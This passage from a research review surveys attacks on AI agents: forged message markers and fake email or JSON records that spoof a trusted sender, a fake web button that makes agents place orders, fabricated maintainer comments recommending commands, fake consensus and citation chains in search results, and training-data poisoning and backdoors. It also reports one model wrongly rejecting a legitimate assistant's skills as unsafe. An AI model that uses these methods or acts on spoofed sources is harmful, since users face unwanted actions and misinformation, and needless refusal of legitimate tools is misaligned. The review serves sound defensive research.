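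They measured the Userness of the command without the surrounding text and sampled 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness, so merely claiming that the command came from the user moved it towards the model's representation of user text. In the paper's regression, which also compares templates that declare the same role, a 10-point rise in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

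The probe takes its reading before the agent writes anything, so the reading predicts the outcome. It is weaker evidence that Userness causes the outcome, because wording that raises Userness might also make a command more persuasive in some other way. The experiment also used gpt-oss-20b, the easiest target in the study. When Ye and colleagues tried ordinary injected commands on several models, gpt-oss-20b followed them 26% of the time and the others at most 2%. The paper also reports that a model can trust text imitating its private reasoning the way it trusts its own conclusions.

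In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) provide a partial check on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For each model, they scored 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs and measured how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing would give 0.5. Role probes reached 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for attacks that succeeded, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for attacks that failed. Confusion was therefore associated with success on both models, though only slightly on Gemma. A score based on how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task was better at distinguishing successful attacks from harmless inputs, at 0.95 and 0.89.

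Gupta and Tembey's test is not a strict replication. The untrusted text was inside the user's message, where high Userness would have been correct, so they measured Systemness instead. Systemness is a less promising signal if, in other models as in gpt-oss-20b, it depends mainly on the text's position.

### Forged message boundaries on newer models

Ye and colleagues argue that models with excellent scores on injection tests have memorised known attacks and still cannot identify the speaker. If so, an attack that convincingly fakes the speaker's identity should work even on recent commercial models. Edelman and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by placing requests in tool results, phrased as a user would phrase them and surrounded by imitation message markers. The imitations were ordinary text, so the official labels stayed correct.

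Models refuse some malicious tasks no matter who asks, so Edelman and colleagues also measured how often each model carried out the same task when the real user asked for it. The tasks came from the office section of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated jobs for agents.

| Model | Carried out for the real user | Carried out when injected | Injected rate as a share of the user's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
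| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

For four of the six models, a forged request worked about as well as a real one. In a second test with harmless tasks, the forgeries succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). These conditions favoured the attacker, who could insert any characters into a tool result. A tool that filters out or alters imitation markers would make the attack harder.

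The same study found that models judge the source of a text by its structure as well as its style. Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent a given passage. Some conversations had misleading style and no false structural markers, and others had false markers around random text. All the models often answered wrongly in both cases, but some relied more on style and others more on structure. In a small experimental model, training against attacks that imitate style made attacks with false markers more effective. Similar training of Qwen3.5-27B did not stop attacks with false markers.

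Role probes may be more useful as detectors. The surrounding program has a record of each passage's true role, so it can flag any passage that the probe classifies differently. Probes that Edelman and colleagues trained on random tokens separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly. Gupta and Tembey's lower scores are consistent with this result because some of their attacks order the model to ignore its rules without posing as anyone, which leaves less role confusion to detect. Only someone with access to a model's activations can run the check, which excludes most customers of commercial models.

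### A false sender inside a correctly labelled result

Even a model that always distinguished tool results from user messages would still have to tell sources apart within a single tool result, which can mix text from several of them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) studies attacks that exploit this mixing.

When an agent fetches an email, the mail tool returns a record with an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body. The whole record arrives under one correct tool tag, but the mail service supplies only the identifier and the sender's address. The person who wrote the email supplies the subject and the body. Choi and colleagues call data that the tool or service generates "trusted" and data that an outsider can control "untrusted". Web-server logs also mix trusted and untrusted fields.

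In their notation, I is the instructions from the developer and the user, D_T is the trusted data, D_U is the untrusted data and D_A is the attacker's text. The sign ‖ means that one text contains another, and ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output. A successful instruction injection satisfies

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

and a successful agent data injection satisfies

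LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical, because in both attacks the attacker can write only in an untrusted field. The right-hand sides show that the model responds to an instruction injection as if the developer or user had written D_A, and to a data injection as if the mail service had written it. A defence that keeps data from acting as instructions therefore does not prevent data injection.

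An attacker can send an email from their own address whose body imitates the end of one email record and the start of another, with Alice named as the sender of the second. The mail tool returns one record with a long body, but the model reads it as two emails, one of them from Alice. If the user has told the agent to act only on Alice's requests, the agent can follow that instruction and still do what the attacker wants. Choi and colleagues used this method on ChatGPT and Claude, each connected to an email account, and both named the false sender when asked who had written. The damage depends on how far a model defers to a named source.

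The field is "trusted" only in the sense that the attacker cannot write in it directly. Choi and colleagues assume that the mail service is honest and works properly. If someone deceives the mail service about a sender, the trusted field will be wrong before the model reads it.

### Why the punctuation need not be right

Many tools return records in JSON, a text format that puts names and values in quotation marks and encloses each record in curly braces. If an email's body contains a quotation mark, the program that writes the JSON escapes it by putting a backslash in front, which marks it as part of the content. A parser, the kind of program that normally reads JSON, always applies this rule, so an attacker's quotation mark cannot end the field. Older injection attacks on databases work only when the attacker gets an exact separator past this kind of protection.

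A language model infers structure from how the text looks as a whole, so a separator that a parser would reject can still work. Against GPT-5.2, JSON attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly quotation marks, and 38.8% with dollar signs in place of quotation marks. A believable overall layout mattered more than the exact separator. Across the six models tested, complete imitation records succeeded 31% to 43% of the time, while loose fields that did not form a proper record succeeded only 12% to 20% of the time.

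The attacker needs to know roughly what the real records look like. Anyone can learn this by reading the code of an open-source tool or watching the output of one that runs on their own computer. Formats that exist only on a company's servers are harder to discover, but Choi and colleagues recovered several by getting the models to output them.

### Tests on six models

Choi and colleagues built 157 test cases to measure the weakness in models tested without a full agent. In 112 cases, the data were JSON records of calendar events, files, emails, paper reviews, and issues and comments from the code-sharing site GitHub. The other 45 used web pages. The questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks in which the model returned the attacker's data. Utility is the share of questions the model answered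 correctly with no attack.

The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all from the second half of 2025. On JSON, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 31.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking means little, because all six rates match whole numbers of successes out of 67 attempts, and the best and worst models would then differ by only eight successful attacks.

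The models differed more on web pages. The attack success rate was 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 100% for both OpenAI models. The attack was easier here because the web agents that the test imitates do not escape separators, so exact copies get through.

A web agent typically reads a page as a list of numbered elements and clicks by giving a number. An attacker can therefore write a product review that includes a fake entry for a "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the agent tries to read more reviews, it places an order instead. Choi and colleagues made this work on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.

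They also posted a GitHub comment that included a fake comment from a project maintainer recommending a harmful command. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI treated the fake comment as the maintainer's. By default, these programs ask the user before running a command, but Claude Code's explanation repeated the false attribution, so a user who approved the command would be relying on the agent's mistake about its source.

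Training a model to resist injected instructions seems to help very little against injected data. In a full agent built on GPT-5.2, AgentDojo's standard injected commands succeeded 0.2% of the time, while data injection succeeded 49.1% of the time. The 0.2% figure probably understates the risk from injected instructions, since Edelman and colleagues' forged user requests succeeded 47.8% of the time on the later GPT-5.4, in a more permissive version of the same test suite.

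### Random names and stripped separators

One remedy is to make the trusted structure hard to imitate. Choi and colleagues added six random characters to every JSON field name, so "sender" might become "sender_f7x9k2", and told the model to trust only fields with the right ending. They also replaced the element numbers on web pages with random identifiers. Another remedy is to strip quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields before the model reads them. The table gives the range across the six models, and the figures for random names assume that the attacker does not guess them.

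| | No defence | Random names | Separators stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON: ASR | 31.3–43.3% | 0–3.0% | 0–3.0% |
| JSON: utility | 81.2–84.8% | 74.1–83.9% | 67.9–72.3% |
| Web pages: ASR | 33.3–100% | 0% | 0–26.7% |
| Web pages: utility | 97.8–100% | 97.8–100% | 67.2–80.6% |

Stripping every character that can serve as a false separator damages ordinary content that needs those characters, such as web links and file paths. A narrower filter would do less damage, but it would miss attacks because so many different characters can be used this way.

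Random names reduced utility much less. On JSON, the two Claude models lost 5 to 7 points, and the other four models changed by less than a point. On web pages, the protection depends on keeping the identifier secret. When Choi and colleagues gave the attacker the correct identifier, ASR rose back to between 60% and 100%.

With JSON, ASR stayed at 3% or below even when the attacker had the correct ending, so secrecy cannot explain the result. The added instruction about which fields to trust may account for much of it, perhaps by making the models more careful about structure. Testing the instruction without the random endings would show whether this is right. If it is, the JSON figures are weak evidence of how well random names would work by themselves.

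Random names also fail to stop some attacks even when the names stay secret. They were one of seven defences that the team tried in the full agent, where they cut the attack success rate only from 49.1% to 28.7%, while utility fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. Many of the remaining attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For instance, an agent adding up bank transactions included the fake one even though its field names had the wrong endings.

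### Vendor responses

The button attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which already gave each page element a random identifier. Choi and colleagues reported their attacks to the affected vendors before publication. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Woohyuk Choi said the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned", according to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026). As of July 2026, there were no public reports of criminals using the technique.

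Choi also expects attackers to keep recovering the hidden formats, because a company's large and small models tend to share one, and it is easier to extract from the small models. It is less clear whether newer models still accept the false records. Edelman and colleagues tested newer commercial models with forged user messages but not with forged fields.

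## Borrowed authority and false agreement between sources

A model that reads every label correctly still has to decide how much weight to give the named source. An attacker can exploit this by using the name of a source to which the model gives more weight, or by inventing several sources that agree. Inventing sources also counts as source spoofing, because it hides the fact that one person wrote them all. Both methods can work without an instruction that a filter could catch.

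### What a source's name is worth

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the odds that a claim is true after reading a report of it equal the odds before reading it multiplied by the report's likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance that the source would make the report if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would make it if the claim were false.

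Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a medical journal would publish it with probability 90% if it were true and 10% if it were false. Publication multiplies the odds by 9, to 9 to 9, so the claim is now 50% likely. If an anonymous account would post the claim whether or not it were true, its post multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the probability at 10%.

The journal's reputation counts only if the journal really published the report. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker is using its name and would publish the claim whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is then

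(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 3.3

and the claim is 27% likely instead of 50%. The right weight for a name therefore depends on how hard the name is to fake, as well as on how reliable its owner is.

### Identical content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how much names influence models. The researchers gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They did the same with research papers and journals, and with products and online shops. Because they balanced the order, a model that judged only the content would have picked each name about half the time. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with each other. All twelve were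 fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

In a test with real news, the models chose one of three articles about each of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names shifted the choices noticeably, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it.

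These preferences also affected agents' choices among real search results, which differ in quality as well as in name. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 search agents in October 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which chose products, hotels and scholarly papers from live results. They compared pairs of items in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted only cases where the agent chose just one of the two. Agents chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a site the model preferred and the better item came from a site it avoided. The figure was 2% with the sites reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

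Items from different sites may also differ in ways that the list of requirements did not cover. Song and colleagues therefore swapped the site labels and left the titles and content unchanged. In all three domains, every model chose the same items more often when they carried a preferred site's label.

### The case for trusting a name

These preferences are partly sensible. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% for papers on computer vision. A reader with no time to check a paper would do something similar.

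Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found a similar pattern in models that read images. They changed only the masthead on screenshots of news articles and had the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B rate the source's credibility. Its ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings of their factual accuracy, although with so few outlets the true correlation could be much lower. They conclude that most of the model's reliance on outlet names is warranted. But the masthead affected the rating about 1.8 times as strongly as the quality of the article's evidence, and the model still rated an article full of warning signs as credible when it carried a respected outlet's masthead.

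Preferring a reputable outlet is reasonable when the article is genuine, but it also helps impersonators, because anyone can paste a logo onto a screenshot. Khan and colleagues found that models usually treat an outlet's web address or social-media handle like its name, as long as the two look alike. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its real handle, @apfactcheck. If models rely on resemblance, they could prefer a convincing lookalike address to a genuine but unfamiliar one. Khan and colleagues describe impersonation as a potential risk, and it seems a serious one wherever a model takes the source's name from the text itself. Relying on a site's reputation is much easier to defend when the surrounding software has checked that the page came from that site.

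### False claims with good credentials

Choosing between identical articles does little harm. The danger is greater when the credited source says something false.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not have learned the answer in training. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the claims to different kinds of invented source. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social-media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

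*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested how models respond to a one-line endorsement of a wrong answer to an exam question. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of medical questions correctly without help. An endorsement from a first-year medical student lowered this by 2 percentage points, while one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 36 points and made the model more confident. The general pattern is plausible, but some of the other numbers are odd. Qwen2.5-14B did better on algebra questions with a wrong hint than with no hint, which suggests that its no-hint score was unreliable. Mammen and colleagues also read the answer probabilities directly instead of letting the models write out their reasoning, so the results may not apply to reasoning models in normal use.

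Newer commercial models also defer to credentials. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. The researchers added a sentence supporting a wrong option and varied who supported it. The models switched to the wrong answer far more often when a credible outside source, such as an expert or a textbook, supported it than when the user did. They also switched more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Following a source that is right 90% of the time is good practice, but the models' only evidence for that figure was the prompt, where an attacker can write any figure.

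A result from a lookup tool was among the most persuasive sources. But most models were swayed nearly as much when the user merely said that a tool had given the answer, so the tool channel itself explains only a small part of the effect.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, reached a similar conclusion from a simpler task, in which Claude Opus 5 had to name the colour code assigned to an item or abstain. When a tool result contained a false code, Opus 5 gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 in a repeat four days later. It never did so when the false code appeared in one of the assistant's own earlier messages. In a third experiment, the user announced that two records would follow, one from a tool and one in plain text. Opus 5 gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in 60 of 60 when it was in the plain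 text. Whether a record is presented as something to consult seems to matter more than whether it arrives as a tool result or as plain text.

Marking the tool's record as "unchecked" did not help in Bronder's first experiment, where Opus 5 adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. But in a separate run where Opus 5 had access to a reliable checking tool, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code.

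Shapira and colleagues found that prompts that made a model less responsive to users also made it less responsive to good sources. They also gave the models correct suggestions on questions they had got wrong. Across helpful and harmful suggestions together, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. But Opus 5 adopted answers from apparently trustworthy sources just 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A low rate of accepting false claims is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless the rate for true claims is also known.

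A model may act on a claim it distrusts. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, had five models rate the credibility of 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, then asked them to follow the notices. The models carried out the harmful action for between 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. A general warning about misinformation cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7% of all false notices, but also cut its completion of genuine requests from 89% to 48%.

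### When agreement is evidence

Several sources that agree are usually more convincing than one, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake separately. This assumes that the reports are independent, meaning that once a reader knows whether the claim is true, one source's report does not change the chance that another source reports the same thing. A reader can multiply the likelihood ratios only if this assumption holds.

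Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10% and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Where the reports came from | Combined ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 | 31% |
| Three independent reports | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 88% |
| Three copies of one report | 4 | 31% |
| Three reports by someone who would publish them whether or not the claim was true | 1 | 10% |

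A reader who sees three matching pages often cannot tell which of the last three rows applies, and even a small chance of copying matters. Suppose each source would report the claim with probability 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. A 10% chance that all three reports are copies lowers the combined ratio from 64 to about 20, and the probability that the claim is true from 88% to 69%. A 50% chance lowers the probability to 41%. The drop is large because three independent sources would all report a false claim less than 1% of the time, while a single source that the others copy would report it 20% of the time.

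Counting how many sources agree is also riskier on the web than in a power grid. A grid has a fixed number of meters, so an attacker has to take over existing ones to form a majority, while on the web they can add as many new sources as they like.

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models distinguish real agreement from repetition. They set a government source against a social-media user who gave a different answer. Adding a second user with an identical table of facts moved the probabilities toward the social-media answer by 34 percentage points on average, enough to make every model favour it. Showing the first user's table twice, without adding a user, moved them by 30 points. Listing both users above a single table moved them by only 6 points. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text, and the number of users mattered little.

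Telling the models in a prompt that repetition should not influence them reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether a table appeared once or twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training removed up to 79% of the repetition effect and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. The training does not teach a model to recognise independent confirmation, which deserves more weight than a single report.

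### SearchGEO

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests false agreement most directly. Its framework, SearchGEO, measures how often a search agent recommends an attacker's product. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of designing web pages to appear in AI answers.

They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which password manager to use. Each model answered every question once with ordinary search results and once under each of six attacks, or 308 cases per model. The attacks replaced either the top result or the top three:

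- **Hidden instructions:** commands to the agent in parts of a page that a browser does not display.
- **Hidden facts:** false evidence in the same hidden places.
- **Misleading snippet:** a recommendation in the short summary below a search result, with a neutral page behind it.
- **Forged authority:** one source made to look institutional or expert.
- **False consensus:** three sources of different kinds, such as a review, a forum post and a news article, that recommend the product without citing each other.
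- **Citation chain:** an authoritative-looking source, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both.

An attack counted as a success if the agent's answer recommended the attacker's product. Hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time on average, misleading snippets 1.2% and hidden facts 2.4%. Forged authority succeeded 14.2% of the time, false consensus 24.8% and citation chains 37.2%. With no attack, none of the models recommended the product.

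| Model | All six attacks | Forged authority | False consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
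| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Citation chains worked better than false consensus on every model outside the Gemini family except Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, where the two attacks tied because both almost always failed. A citation chain should be less persuasive, because its three sources openly depend on one another, while the three sources in a false consensus appear separate.

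These rates assume that the attacker has already reached the top of the search results, which is often the hard part. But Chen and colleagues did not allow the fake pages to impersonate real institutions, so the figures for forged authority cover only invented credentials. Impersonating an institution that the models already favour might work better.

The ASR also doesn't count partial successes. In 15% of the failed citation-chain attacks, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's product without recommending it.

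### Distinct sources and repeated ones

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, with different numbers of fake sources. False consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. The results barely changed when they repeated the same forged authority two or three times, or when they changed the position of the fake results in the list.

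This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues' finding that repeating one source's table easily swayed models, but the settings were very different. They tested older open models that had to choose an answer immediately, while Gemini 3 Flash could search again and write a full answer. One author writing in three voices can still fool an agent that ignores exact copies. The extra sources in Chen and colleagues' test also added new text and arguments, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the apparent number of sources.

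### A defence prompt and a wrongful rejection

Chen and colleagues tested a defence prompt based on OWASP's guidance. They instructed the agent to rank sources by quality, treat web content as possibly hostile and require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. The last requirement is weak against false consensus, which supplies three sources that look independent. The agent needs some way to check their independence, such as by looking up who registered the sites or where their claims first appeared.

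The two most robust models also seem to have resisted the attacks for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged results as apparently coordinated and based its answers on the rest. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, which suggests it relied mainly on knowledge from training. That knowledge is a good defence against an invented password manager but less useful for anything new.

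A smaller test supports this reading. Chen and colleagues asked both models which add-on, or "skill", to install for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. When three fake sources recommended an invented skill, GPT-5.4 mini accepted it in all 10 scenarios and gave the command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted it. With only ordinary search results, GPT-5.4 mini answered sensibly in all 10 scenarios, but Claude gave no useful answer in any of them, and in 8 it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe.

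The wrongful rejections may be specific to OpenClaw, since Claude made none in three checks on a similar assistant. The GPT models' tendency to accept invented skills was more general. In 18 scenarios across three assistants, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 and the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

### The Pravda network

The best-known real attempt to create false agreement is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin material in many languages. VIGINUM, France's agency for monitoring foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. According to a summary by Sadeghi, who led research on the network at the news-rating company NewsGuard, the American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, counted 182 domains a year later, publishing about 3.6 million articles a year.

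The sites produce no original reporting. They collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR found that Telegram channels supplied 80% of the German site's sources. A hundred Pravda sites carrying the same story are therefore close to the case in the third row of the earlier table. If the original source would have published the story whether or not it was true, they belong in the fourth row.

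In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots included ChatGPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, according to The Decoder. About a third of the answers repeated the false claims. The American Sunlight Project had already used the term "LLM grooming" for the suspected strategy of flooding the web with text so that it ends up in models' training data or search results.

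In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a small audit that found little evidence of grooming. They attributed chatbots' references to Pravda sites mainly to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search turns up whatever else exists. Some questions produced no such references, including whether Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, which the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* lists as a NewsGuard question.

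Later audits mostly fit the data-void explanation. In January 2026 the research initiative Policy Genome asked six models about seven well-known Russian narratives, such as those about the Bucha massacre. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were generally accurate, according to 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне*. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) instead chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

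In July 2026, the think tank Demos found rates between these extremes in 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian front group. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin and 52% refuted them.

These audits used different models, questions and scoring, so comparisons between them are only suggestive. Their percentages also do not estimate how often ordinary users see propaganda, because the auditors chose questions for which propaganda was available. In NDR's test, chatbots cited the Pravda network in only 2 of 30 answers.

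Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations, because a propagandist can get the most from a large number of articles by aiming them at neglected topics. But volume matters less if data voids explain most of the problem. In that case, a few pages on an obscure subject may have more effect than another million articles on the war, and reliable coverage of that subject would help more than blocking duplicate sites.

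The audits also don't show whether the network has changed any model's parameters, because a chatbot with web search can find a Pravda page while answering even if its training data contained none. At least one developer has still taken precautions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the network's domains from a multilingual model's training data.

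## How poisoned training data changes a model, and how much is needed

A propaganda page in a chatbot's training set can affect any answer the model gives, even after the site goes offline. The size of the effect depends on both the page and the rest of the training set, so poisoning is hard to plan or rule out.

### A problem within a problem

Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest total error on the training set D. An attacker who can add up to k examples has to choose them so that the resulting parameters serve the attacker's purpose. If P is the set of added examples, L is the training error and G is a score for how well the model serves the attacker, the attacker's problem is to

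choose P, with at most k examples, to maximise G(θ*),

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

Researchers call this a bilevel (two-level) problem because the attacker's optimisation contains the developer's. If an attacker wants an intrusion detector to miss a break-in, G might be the probability that the detector labels the break-in "normal".

Attackers can rarely solve this exactly. To score a candidate P, they would have to train a model on it, and outsiders usually know neither the rest of D nor the developer's settings. Simple models allow a shortcut. In 2012, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov attacked support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes of examples so that the gap around it is as wide as possible. Only a few examples near the gap determine where the boundary lies, so the researchers could calculate how moving one of those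 examples would shift it. They added a mislabelled example and moved it step by step in whichever direction most increased the classifier's errors.

People who poison language models mostly skip this calculation. They write documents that show the behaviour they want and rely on training to make the model reproduce it. When such an attack works, the amount of poison used is an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because a better choice of P might have worked with less.

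### Damage, targeted errors and backdoors

Attackers' goals fall into three groups, which differ in what the developer would notice.

| Goal | Example in an intrusion detector | Results on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | It mislabels traffic of all kinds | Worse |
| Targeted error | It labels one particular intruder's traffic "normal" | Almost unchanged |
| Backdoor | It labels any traffic "normal" if a chosen string is present | Almost unchanged |

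*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of poisoning attacks, from those that cause general damage to backdoors, which leave accuracy on clean inputs intact. The simplest way to cause general damage is to flip labels at random. Targeted errors differ from backdoors in that they need no trigger.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) represents a poisoned example as a modified clean one. A trigger function T alters the input and a label function ℓ alters the answer, so (x, y) becomes (T(x), ℓ(y)). If T changes nothing, the attack has no trigger. The poison is clean-label if a human reviewer would still judge the answer correct, and dirty-label otherwise.

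Dirty-label poisoning is easier to make effective than clean-label poisoning, but it is also easier to spot, because an attack record marked "normal" will look wrong to any analyst who reads it. A clean-label attacker could add the trigger to harmless traffic that is correctly marked "normal", hoping that the detector will learn to associate the trigger with harmless traffic. But the detector can already recognise this traffic from its other features, so it is unlikely to learn much about the trigger. In a 2019 study of images, Alexander Turner and colleagues addressed this problem by making the natural features harder to learn from.

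Fendley and colleagues trace backdoors in deep neural networks to BadNets, a 2017 study by Tianyu Gu and colleagues. Gu's team digitally added stickers to images of stop signs and mislabeled those images. The trained network misread stop signs with stickers and read other signs normally. Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. An attacker who can only post text on the web is limited to data poisoning.

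### Getting poison into a training set

For years, most researchers assumed that an attacker could insert examples into training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could do so.

For copyright and storage reasons, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. Someone who buys an expired domain on the list can therefore replace its images for everyone who downloads the dataset afterward. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. At 2023 prices, it would have cost $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for a year.

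The attack works only if people still download from old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message each time. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total. They could not change the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already named the object they wanted the model to identify. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time.

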